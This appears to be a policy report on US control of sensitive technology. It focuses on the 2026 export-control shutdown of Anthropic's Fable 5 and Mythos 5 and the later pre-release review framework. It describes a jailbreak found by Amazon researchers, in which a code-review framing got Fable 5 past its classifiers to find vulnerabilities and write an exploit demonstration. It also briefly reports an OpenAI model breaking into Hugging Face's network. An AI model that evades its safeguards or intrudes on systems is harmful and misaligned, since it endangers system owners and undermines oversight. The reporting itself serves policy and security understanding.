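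The deal's existence became public within days. On 15 October an agency spokeswoman confirmed it to the Associated Press but would not give the price (Lumpkin, 2001, *Military buys exclusive rights to commercial satellite's pictures of war zone*). In November the agency extended the contract, which kept the pictures from the public until at least 5 January 2002 (UPI, 2001). The agency let the arrangement lapse after about 90 days in total.

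The purchase worked because nobody else was selling pictures as sharp. Dawn's *Pentagon blocks news pictures to media* reported that Israeli, French and Indian satellites had lower resolution, and that a sharper American one, QuickBird, would not deliver images before February. QuickBird's owner said it would not object to selling the government its whole capacity over Afghanistan too. Rowberg warned that both shutter control and exclusive purchases would become less effective as foreign satellites multiplied.

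A quarter of a century later, the US government was still restricting satellite images, this time through a request to a company. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, the American company Planet Labs began delaying its images of the country by 14 days. In April it announced that, at the government's request, it would "voluntarily withhold" images of Iran, the Gulf states and nearby conflict zones until the war ended, though it would release some case by case. The Pentagon would not say whether it had asked satellite companies for restrictions, according to TheWrap's *Satellite Company Halts Distribution of Images That Help Press Cover Iran War*. Other companies also tightened access, and not all of them said the government had asked them to.

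*Breaking Orbital Silence* (SatNews, 2026) reported that Planet Labs had restored access to its Middle East images by July, but the restored access may have been brief. In November, *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026) cited a New York Times report that the Trump administration was putting new pressure on satellite companies.

### Influenza research

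In 2011 Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin each made a version of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. Ferrets catch influenza much as people do, so the results suggested that H5N1 might be able to cause a human pandemic. The US National Institutes of Health helped fund both groups, which submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

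In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, recommended publishing the conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the experiments. The government asked the authors and the two journals to do this, since it had no ready legal power to stop the journals from printing unclassified research. The request and the reasons for it were public, and only the experimental details were to be withheld.

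The journals were willing to cooperate if the government found a way to give the full details to scientists who needed them, for example to watch for the same mutations in wild birds. This plan for trusted access was never carried out. Officials had no system ready for deciding who should qualify, and nobody could have taken back the copies once they were shared. Many people had also already read or heard about the work.

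In February 2012, experts meeting at the World Health Organization favoured publishing in full. At the end of March, the advisory board reversed itself after reviewing revised papers, unanimously on Kawaoka's and by 12 votes to 6 on Fouchier's. The Dutch government had separately insisted that Fouchier get an export licence for his manuscript, and granted it in April. *Nature* published in May and *Science* in June, six months after the request.

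### The cases side by side

| Case | Who held it | Tool | What the public knew | How long it held | Why it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission papers, 1940 | University physicists | Self-censorship through journals | That journals were censoring, but not which results | About two years, then military secrecy to 1945 | The army took over the work, and the bomb revealed it |
| Hydrogen bomb article, 1979 | A magazine | Injunction under the Atomic Energy Act | The lawsuit, but not the disputed details | About six months | Somebody else published |
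| Encryption inventions, 1978 | A professor and a few engineers | Secrecy orders | Nothing, until the inventors complained | Eight weeks and six months | Bad publicity and internal review |
| Encryption papers, early 1980s | A few dozen researchers | Voluntary review by the NSA | The procedure, but not the NSA's full reasons | Some years, with disputed success | The field outgrew it |
| Encryption exports, to 2000 | Software companies | Export licences | The rules, but not what the NSA could break | Decades | Foreign supply, online commerce and lawsuits |
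| Images of Afghanistan, 2001 | One company | Exclusive purchase | The deal, but at first not the price | About 90 days | The agency stopped buying |
| Images of the Iran war, 2026 | Several companies | Request | One company's account of it | About three months at first | Planet Labs restored access, though new pressure followed |
| H5N1 papers, 2011–12 | Two university groups and two journals | Request | The request and the reasons, but not the methods | Six months | The advisers changed their minds |

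The US government went to court in only one of these cases, and it dropped the suit before the appeals court ruled. It never tested shutter control in court, and when Congress examined secrecy orders in 1980, no judge had reviewed one. Requests and purchases gave officials much of what they wanted without the risk of a ruling against them. The 2026 requests to AI developers fit this pattern.

The table also probably makes control look more fragile than it was. It can include only cases that became public, and those are disproportionately ones where somebody objected or the government gave up. Newspapers reported the cases of Davida and Nicolai in 1978, but the government imposed 43 secrecy orders on unmarked patent applications in the following fiscal year, and most of those inventors seem to have kept quiet, as the law required.

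### Which precedent fits AI?

Frontier AI is built by a few private developers, and the satellite cases are the closest match in this respect. A handful of companies control the equipment, and the government can reach them with a phone call. Planet Labs' restrictions are especially similar to the launch of GPT-5.6. In both cases, the company said it was voluntarily complying with a government request, and some customers still got access case by case.

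Satellite imagery is a weaker precedent for AI when it comes to money. In 2001 the satellite industry had never made a profit and depended on federal purchases, so $2 million a month was enough to stop a company from selling images of an entire country. Compensating a developer for keeping a model as widely used as Anthropic's off the market would cost far more, which leaves the government to rely on requests and orders.

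The physicists of 1939 show how an agreement among a few laboratories to withhold research can fail. Such an agreement is easy to arrange, but any member can break it, and has a reason to if it suspects that a rival will publish first. AI companies similarly worry that a rival will launch first. A government can help by asking all of them at once to hold back, or by threatening any company that breaks the agreement.

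A developer can cut off access to a hosted model at any time, much as a satellite operator can cut off a feed. Published weights are more like encryption software, which spread around the world once programmers had put it online. Sharing the H5N1 flu papers with selected scientists would have given each of them a permanent copy, whereas a developer can let a trusted partner use a hosted model for a month and then close the account. Trusted access is therefore much more practical for AI than it was for influenza research.

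Officials sometimes compare AI to nuclear weapons, a precedent that suits the chips better than the models. Chips are physical goods that come from a few factories. Stolen model weights would be a worse loss than a stolen bomb design, because a thief needs only enough computers to run them, while a country with the design still has to make the uranium or plutonium.

Cryptography is the closest precedent for frontier AI in its broad civilian use, because millions of people and businesses came to depend on it. Martin Hellman, a Stanford cryptographer, argued in 1980 that the United States had the most to lose from weak public encryption because it was the world's most computerised country. The House Committee on Government Operations quoted him at length. Critics of restrictions on AI models now make much the same argument about software defenders.

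The case against government control is somewhat weaker for frontier AI than it was for encryption. Encryption mostly protects the person who uses it, and the government objected that it also protected the wrong people. A frontier model can be used to defend a network or attack one. The flu research could also be used for protection or harm, but only a small number of laboratories could have used it at all. Frontier AI has hundreds of millions of users and can do harm directly, a combination that no earlier technology in the table had.

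Competing foreign suppliers can undermine government controls. The United States kept limiting encryption exports for years after foreign customers could get strong products elsewhere, and by then the limits mainly hurt American sellers. The government's purchase of Ikonos satellite imagery is a more encouraging precedent. The government needed secrecy for about three months, and the next satellite of that quality was about four months away.

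Open-weight models are four to seven months behind on hacking, so a restriction of a month or two looks more like the Ikonos case, and one of several years looks more like the encryption case. The comparison fails in one respect, because QuickBird's arrival in orbit was public, whereas a foreign laboratory can finish a model without telling anyone, so officials may keep restricting an American model after their reason for doing so has gone.

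## How did the US cut off access to two Anthropic models in June 2026?

On 12 June 2026 Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before letting any foreign national use two models it had launched three days earlier. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched the models off for everyone. The restrictions lasted 18 days. Reporters obtained copies of Lutnick's letters, so the legal terms are well documented. The reasons for the restrictions are much less certain, because accounts of them come mostly from Anthropic, which had a product to defend, and from anonymous officials.

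### From launch to shutdown

The two models were Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying system, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong filters against hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing. Both are different from Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from the public in April but shared with vetted organisations through the same programme.

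Officials were already uneasy about who had the April model. Herrera and Nolan (2026) reconstruct the episode in *The week that changed AI* from interviews with more than half a dozen people involved. They report that the government approved a list Anthropic gave it of 111 organisations that would get Mythos. According to a Washington Post report they cite, Anthropic then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic cut off the telecoms company quickly when the government asked. The Post also reported that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 launched.

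The immediate trigger was a warning from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, whose researchers had found a jailbreak in Fable 5. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it during a scheduled call with the White House about another matter, and officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. At least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). It is unclear whose idea the testing was, though an unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026).

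Accounts of 12 June differ on whether Anthropic had a fair chance to respond. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get the company to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said a 1 p.m. call gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without further details. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., nearly three hours after the reported deadline, and users had lost access by about 10 p.m. The letter and the shutdown are well established, but the accounts of the earlier calls come from people defending their own side.

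### What did Amazon's researchers find?

Anthropic described the jailbreak as narrow in its first statement. The company wrote that the government had given it only "verbal evidence" and that the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws, according to The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable*.

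On 30 June Anthropic said that Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Three less capable models, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

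Anthropic says Fable 5 was supposed to refuse such ordinary requests because its classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block dangerous requests, are deliberately set to block many harmless ones too. A jailbreak can therefore get some blocked requests through without helping an attacker much, which Anthropic says is what happened here. The company wrote that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, which would unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour.

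The administration's supporters described a much more serious problem. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the White House, wrote that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) contrasts this account with Anthropic's. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had taken the finding seriously instead of dismissing it as isolated.

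Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report and sided with Anthropic. She told Axios that the researchers had found vulnerabilities by asking the questions defenders normally ask. Her view carries some weight because she saw the evidence, though Anthropic showed it to her.

Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the results in Amazon's report were unremarkable, but weaker evidence that the technique was harmless, because a skilled attacker might have used it to get more out of Fable 5 than Amazon's researchers did. Anthropic says the technique did not expose any ability unique to its Mythos models. Officials offered no public technical analysis to contradict this.

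### How one letter could bind one company

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of civilian technology that also has military uses. BIS, the department's export-control office, normally does this by publishing rules and a list of controlled items, so every company can see what needs a licence.

In urgent cases, BIS can send a company an "is informed" letter, which tells that company alone that it now needs a licence for certain exports. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public comment. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China. Commerce does not publish the letters, and the public learned of the June one because Anthropic announced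 it.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, sets out the two legal grounds Lutnick gave. The first is a section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Reuters, which saw a copy of the letter, reported in Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) that Lutnick cited this risk. But he gave no basis for believing the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

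Each legal ground has a weakness. The military-intelligence rule concerns a short list of countries, but the letter covered Canadians as well as Russians. The power over emerging technologies isn't limited to particular countries, but the act requires interagency and public-notice steps before officials identify a technology as "emerging". In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked whether Commerce had taken those steps. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was required. Commerce could argue that interim controls exist for cases that cannot wait.

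The letter also covered foreign persons inside the United States, because releasing technology to them counts as a deemed export. US citizens and lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign persons, but an Anthropic engineer on a work visa does, and therefore lost access to the models. The requirement would last until BIS revised or withdrew it, and in the meantime Anthropic could apply for licences through an online portal, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

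A rule based on nationality forces a shutdown when a company does not know its users' nationalities. A developer can usually block requests by country, and Anthropic was already keeping foreign adversaries out. But a request from Ohio could come from an American or a visiting foreign student. Many requests also come through other companies' software that passes on its users' questions, and Greenberg Traurig warned clients that a nationality rule could cover these indirect users too. To avoid a shutdown, Anthropic would have had to check every user's status, and its business customers would have had to check their staff. Anthropic had a few hours to comply, and Lutnick had threatened criminal and civil penalties if it did not.

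### Is answering a prompt an export?

A hosted model never leaves the developer's servers, so the government's legal case depends on what the government was controlling. Rozenshtein distinguishes between the model's weights, its answers and access to the running model.

The weights are the easiest to fit into export law, because a file of weights is technology that someone can copy and carry abroad. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule brought weights under export control in January 2025. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, saying that it "would have stifled American innovation". Even if the rule had survived, it would not have covered ordinary use of Fable 5, because users never receive the weights. A control on weights would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign staff, some of whom were presumably needed to fix the jailbreak.

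The regulations could cover the models' answers to some prompts. They define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item, which might include a working attack on a computer network but would not include an ordinary cooking recipe. Lutnick restricted the models as a whole and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone build.

That leaves access, where the main obstacle is BIS's own past positions. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. According to Mayer Brown, companies have relied widely on these opinions, which were still on the BIS website in June 2026. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access to controlled technology. The House would have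 had little reason to pass it if BIS already had that power.

The government's best reply is that users can copy a model through distillation, so access might amount to a slow release of the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds by comparing distillation to reverse-engineering object code, the barely readable form that a computer produces from a programmer's source code. A determined engineer can recover something like the source code from it, yet the regulations' deemed-export rule excludes object code. If that laborious process does not count as a release, distillation probably should not either.

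Harvard Law Review also suggests that Anthropic could have relied on an exception for software that is already widely available. If using a model counts as receiving it, Anthropic had arguably already given Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, and the exception might apply. Otherwise, there was no export to control. The argument doesn't help with Mythos 5, which only selected partners had.

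Under the published law, Commerce could probably stop foreigners from obtaining the model weights, but probably not from querying Fable 5. Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, was more favorable to the government and called the framework "at least" plausible on its face. But he also doubted that remote use was an export, and thought a blanket ban would require proof that Anthropic's filters did not work.

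### Could a court have stopped it?

Courts have limited power to review an order like this. Congress exempted decisions under the 2018 act from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people normally use to challenge federal agency decisions as arbitrary or badly reasoned. A company can still argue that Commerce exceeded the powers Congress gave it or violated the Constitution. But a judge who accepted Commerce's reading of "export" would have little power to decide whether the jailbreak was serious enough to justify the order.

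On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that had used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued in the federal court in Washington. It asked the court to cancel the order, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority and that the models were informational materials, which Congress protects from some trade restrictions. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which gave the company most of what it had asked for and left the court little reason to rule on whether the order was lawful.

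The constitutional argument is that the order restricted speech. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground", and they note that earlier court decisions treated published computer code as protected speech. The obvious precedent is the encryption lawsuits of the 1990s, but those plaintiffs wanted to publish their code, whereas Anthropic keeps its models' weights secret. A more ambitious version of the argument is that a chatbot user is both speaker and listener. The blogger thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, doubts this would succeed, since governments already regulate many activities that are equally close to speech.

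No ruling required Commerce to abandon its interpretation of the law. According to S&P Global, Kessler told the House committee that BIS could still restrict a model if its developer did not follow the voluntary review process.

### How the models came back

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by 14 June, but two days later the talks had reached an impasse. The restrictions first changed on 26 June, when Lutnick wrote that he had found "appropriate safeguards" in place for some users of Mythos 5. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the new letter exempted the organisations listed in an annex, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own, so nobody had to check nationalities any more. More than 100 American companies and agencies regained access to Mythos 5. The front page of the letter circulated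 publicly, but without the annex that named them.

Fable 5 stayed offline until 1 July, the day after Lutnick withdrew all the controls. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes a post in which Lutnick cited BIS's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports another post, in which he wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

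The main technical change was a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the technique from Amazon's report in over 99% of cases but also interrupts more harmless coding work. Anthropic also says that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI did say this about the old safeguards, its assessment is hard to reconcile with the claim that their failure had created an emergency.

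CAISI's role in the original decision is unclear. When a member of Congress asked Kessler whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that assessment was CAISI's job. But according to thezvi's post, Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, claimed in late June that CAISI had been under a stop-work order for most of the episode. Both statements could be accurate if CAISI tested Fable 5 before launch and again at the end. In that case, the government may have had no new assessment of its own when it sent the letter.

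On the day the controls ended, Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, report serious jailbreaks quickly, and supply computing power for government testing. Lutnick did not publicly describe these promises as a condition of withdrawing the controls. But Politico had reported on 18 June that the two sides were working on a deal to restore access, so the promises may well have been part of one. The government also kept some influence over who could use Mythos 5. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that it was still coordinating with officials on expanding access to other Glasswing partners, in the US and abroad, although it no longer needed a licence.

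### Emergency, overreaction or retaliation?

The case that the cutoff was a justified emergency measure depends less on the jailbreak than on the underlying model. A jailbreak of Fable 5 is a poor reason for restricting Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to bypass and went only to approved partners. Concern about where Mythos 5 might end up is a better reason, and it fits the legal grounds in the letter, the NSA's earlier lobbying and the dispute over the Korean company. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, also mentions a report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, though the report relied on a single source and Anthropic said officials never raised the matter.

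Hoefer separates two tests that a government might apply. The first is whether a model gives adversaries something they cannot get elsewhere, and the second is whether it has a dangerous ability at all. Anthropic's defence relies on the first test. The second has some merit, because a government cannot take back an ability once it has spread. An administration official told Axios that other models were not a threat because they did not reach the level Mythos had set, which suggests that officials were also comparing models and disagreed with Anthropic only about the result.

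But fear of foreign spies does not explain why the order covered every allied country, or why it ended soon after Anthropic improved one filter. Critics say officials panicked over a narrow flaw. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions. CEPA, a Washington think tank, points out that both the American and British governments had reviewed Fable 5 before its release, and a source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had given notice of the launch several times and heard no objection. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, blames the lack of any standard process or proportionate remedy. That would explain why officials with a real concern imposed an order much broader than the problem.

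The suspicion of retaliation comes from an earlier dispute over military use of Anthropic's models. The Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year, and Anthropic was challenging the label in court. After the June order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that every passing day proved the Pentagon right to have thrown the company out. The government also reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. President Trump approved the decision, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers use Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026), though his approval is little evidence of his motive.

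Several facts count against retaliation as the main cause. The warning came from a company that had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and stood to lose from the shutdown. Sacks, who had often attacked Anthropic, wrote that weekend that the issue "should be easily resolved". Albergotti argues that Anthropic was partly responsible for the alarm because it had said publicly in April that Mythos was too dangerous to release. Within two weeks, the government had also asked OpenAI, which was on much better terms with the White House, to hold back GPT-5.6.

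Officials probably acted out of real worry about the model's spread, but they did so hastily and with a tool made for other purposes. Hostility toward Anthropic may have made them less willing to give it more time. They gave Anthropic an order but OpenAI only a request. However, OpenAI agreed to delay its launch, while officials say Anthropic refused to withdraw its model. The difference in treatment could therefore reflect either a grudge or that refusal.

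## How does the US government now influence who gets new models?

The US government now influences access mainly through voluntary arrangements. Developers show officials a new model before launch, discuss who should get it first, and sometimes agree to wait. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed ten days before the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic, made these practices an official process. A developer can decline to take part, but it then risks export controls, which BIS says it could still use.

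### Company lists and government tests

When Trump signed the order, Anthropic was already sharing its Mythos models through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had a similar programme, Daybreak, for its cyber models. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that Anthropic had planned to extend Mythos to 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. After Commerce lifted its controls, Anthropic kept working with officials on Glasswing, so within three months the government had some involvement in a customer list that the company had started in April.

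Officials also learn about new models by testing them. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the government access to major new models before and after release under earlier agreements with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that houses CAISI. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not include every frontier developer. The May 2026 agreements covered Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, but still left out some frontier developers.

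The agreements give officials advance warning of powerful models but no power to veto a launch. Officials can ask a company to hold back a launch only if they know the model is coming.

### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026, after weeks of infighting in the administration over how restrictive and mandatory the testing should be. A draft would have asked developers to submit models up to 90 days before public release, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. Industry representatives argued that this would slow their products, and the final order allows 30 days.

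Section 3 of the White House's order, which covers access, gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days, until 1 August, to set up the process with help from other offices.

Section 3(a) requires the agencies to develop a classified way of measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The NSA director decides what counts as a covered frontier model after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. Only hacking ability counts under this clause, so a model that was dangerous in biology but poor at hacking would not be covered. The agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company might not see its own model's results.

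Under section 3(b)(i), a developer can ask the government whether a model is covered while the model is still in development. The law firm Latham & Watkins advises companies whose models have significant hacking ability to expect this conversation, since they cannot read the threshold themselves. The process therefore begins in private, and the public has no way of knowing that a company has asked.

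Under section 3(b)(ii) of the order, the government's preview lasts up to 30 days before a model's planned release to trusted partners, not before its public release. The order sets no limit on how long the partners then have the model to themselves. If a developer gives the government a model on 1 March and releases it to partners on 31 March, the public could still be waiting for it in June without anyone having exceeded the 30 days.

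The same clause calls for rules on how the government uses the model, but the order does not specify whether the NSA may look for flaws to exploit as well as flaws to repair. Three days after signing the order, Trump issued a memorandum, NSPM-11, which directs the national-security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their staff. So the government wants these models for its own work as well as for testing.

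Section 3(b)(iii) of the order lets developers "collaborate with the Federal Government to select trusted partners" who get the model early. The stated aims are to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, such as power and water. The order does not define a trusted partner, let excluded organisations appeal, or explain what happens if the company and officials disagree about a partner. Section 2(c) directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models "where appropriate". These smaller organisations are therefore among the intended users, but the order does not give them priority.

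Under section 3(c) of the order, nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore cannot cite section 3 as their authority for demanding a licence, but section 5 confirms that they keep any powers other laws give them. Commerce could therefore impose a licence requirement on Anthropic under export law ten days later. Section 5 also bars anyone from enforcing the order in court, so a developer that felt coerced would have to sue under another law.

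The law firm Ropes & Gray warned that the review windows and the partner tier could "harden into de facto compliance expectations". The Congressional Research Service noted the opposite risk, that big developers might decline to take part or that the criteria might be too narrow to catch dangerous models. The largest American developers have taken part so far, which makes the first concern more pressing. But their participation is only weak evidence that the government pressured them, because a company might also want the government's goodwill, its contracts, or someone to share the blame if a model does harm.

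### What is known about the framework?

On 4 August, White House officials presented the framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other AI companies, and those present agreed to it, according to Fortune (2026). The White House has not published the framework, so almost everything known about its content comes from unnamed people who were briefed on it and spoke to Axios.

Those people may be working from memory. The companies had seen a draft and sent back changes, but at the August meeting the White House did not let them scan or photograph the document, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines*. The general points below are probably right, since several people described them, but the exact wording is much less certain.

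Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* reports that a covered frontier model is a closed model (one whose weights the developer keeps) with state-of-the-art capabilities and national-security risks. The last two terms are not clearly defined, and one source summed up the definition as the government telling companies "you know what I mean". If this account is accurate, the framework could apply more broadly than the order, because a national-security risk need not involve hacking.

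A loose definition has some merit, because models improve so quickly that a fixed score could be out of date within months, and a developer could train a model to score just below a published threshold. But it also leaves companies unsure whether they may launch a model without asking first, and after what happened to Anthropic, most would presumably ask. Developers with less advanced systems will probably be left out, and those not invited to the August meeting did not know what the document contained.

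The framework excludes open-weight models and reportedly states that it should not be read as restricting them once they are released. The exclusion matters little as long as the best open-weight models trail the closed ones, and many open-weight models come from Chinese companies that would be unlikely to submit them to the NSA anyway. But an American company could apparently publish the weights of a frontier model without any review under the framework, and officials would then have missed their best chance to control it.

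During the 30-day review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment, fewer employees could use it, and detailed logs would record who did. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part, with no single office in charge. Involving several offices could catch problems that one would miss, but it makes it harder to tell who is responsible for a delay. At the August meeting, officials encouraged companies to submit versions close to the finished product. Testing these versions is more realistic because the safeguards are in place, but any delay then comes when the company is ready to sell.

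The framework has no process for telling the public about incidents that a model causes before its release. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators. The issue came up in August because an OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face's network in July. A White House official replied only that the administration was still working with industry to put the framework into practice.

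### GPT-5.6, from request to release

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 came out before the framework was finished, so officials and the company had to improvise. OpenAI had already shown the government its plans and the model's abilities. In late June, ONCD and the White House science office asked the company to limit the launch. A source told Axios the reason was GPT-5.6's "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick spoke to Altman on 24 June and wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

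OpenAI's results partly support the comparison with Mythos. OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three versions, was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, while producing about a third as much text. But when OpenAI tested it on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not assemble a complete one. OpenAI rated it below its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. On this evidence, GPT-5.6 was close to the model that Anthropic had chosen to withhold in April, and officials had reason for concern even without a jailbreak.

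The limited preview began on 26 June. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that OpenAI did not name the 20 or so organisations that took part. The Information reported that Altman had told staff he hoped for a more general release a "couple of weeks later". In a public post quoted by the Center for American Progress, he called the change "bad news" and wrote that the company had been planning an open launch.

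CAISI then tested the model further, and OpenAI sent technical experts to stay in Washington and answer questions. On the evening of 7 July, the company announced a general release. The public got GPT-5.6 on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began, which was close to the timing Altman had hoped for.

Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) cites a source who said the administration had given OpenAI the green light. A White House official disputed this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies". The official also pointed to the June order's clause on licensing.

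The official was right that the order did not require OpenAI to get permission, but the statement is an incomplete account of what happened. OpenAI planned an open launch, changed it because officials asked, and went ahead after more tests and meetings. The Center for American Progress overstates what happened when it describes the episode as formalising government approval, since no one can point to a formal decision. Neither OpenAI nor the government has explained what the extra tests found, or what would have happened if they had gone badly, so outsiders cannot tell whether the 13 days made the model safer or only gave officials time to feel comfortable with it.

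### Do officials choose the partners?

CNBC reported in July that partner lists would now need government approval, which the White House disputed. The Next Web concluded from the report that the government had acquired "de facto distribution authority" over frontier AI.

According to Quartz (2026), CNBC cited one person familiar with the matter for its claim that a new programme called GOLD EAGLE would be a central body with the power to decide which partners could join a model's launch. The published descriptions of the programme don't support this claim. *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), a summary by the law firm K&L Gates, describes a voluntary scheme for handling software flaws that has no licensing requirement and doesn't change the order's separate process for choosing partners. CNBC's source may have confused the scheme with that process, or may have known of a plan that officials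 never announced or later dropped.

There is much better evidence for the broad claim that officials have a say over who gets access to new models. According to reporting on Anthropic, the government approved a list of 111 organisations for Mythos. Lutnick's letter of 26 June named the users who could regain access to Mythos 5. Altman described customer-by-customer approval to his staff, who would soon have found out if it was untrue. The order also provides for officials and developers to select partners together.

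All of this evidence concerns particular models in the spring and early summer of 2026. It does not show whether every later partner list needed approval or how often officials rejected a proposed partner.

### GOLD EAGLE

The government set up GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software flaws, under section 2(d) of the June order. It belongs to the Treasury, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA. The White House (2026) announced in July that the clearinghouse was already receiving reports.

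A clearinghouse is useful because AI models can find flaws faster than people can fix them, and several companies may be scanning the same software at once. GOLD EAGLE's staff collect reports through a platform that Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute helped build, and check that each flaw is real and that nobody else is already working on it. Engineers from industry and government then decide which flaws are most urgent and work on repairs. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reports that closed models such as Mythos would also help find flaws.

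This kind of sharing could make a government preview useful to private defenders. If the NSA finds a flaw in hospital software while it has exclusive access to a model, the clearinghouse offers a way to get the flaw fixed before the model is released generally. But the order does not require the NSA to share everything it finds.

The clearinghouse also creates a new target, since a central store of unfixed flaws would be extremely valuable to an attacker. In July, its administrators were still building a system to pass the flaws on without leaks. Its funding is also uncertain, since the Treasury had not specifically asked Congress to fund it in the 2027 budget.

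GOLD EAGLE depends on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, often called CISA 2015. (A different law created the agency known as CISA.) The act protects companies from some legal liability when they share information about cyber threats with each other or with the government. Without that protection, a company's lawyers might advise it not to disclose a flaw because doing so could lead to a lawsuit. A senior White House official told reporters in July that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" if Congress let the law expire.

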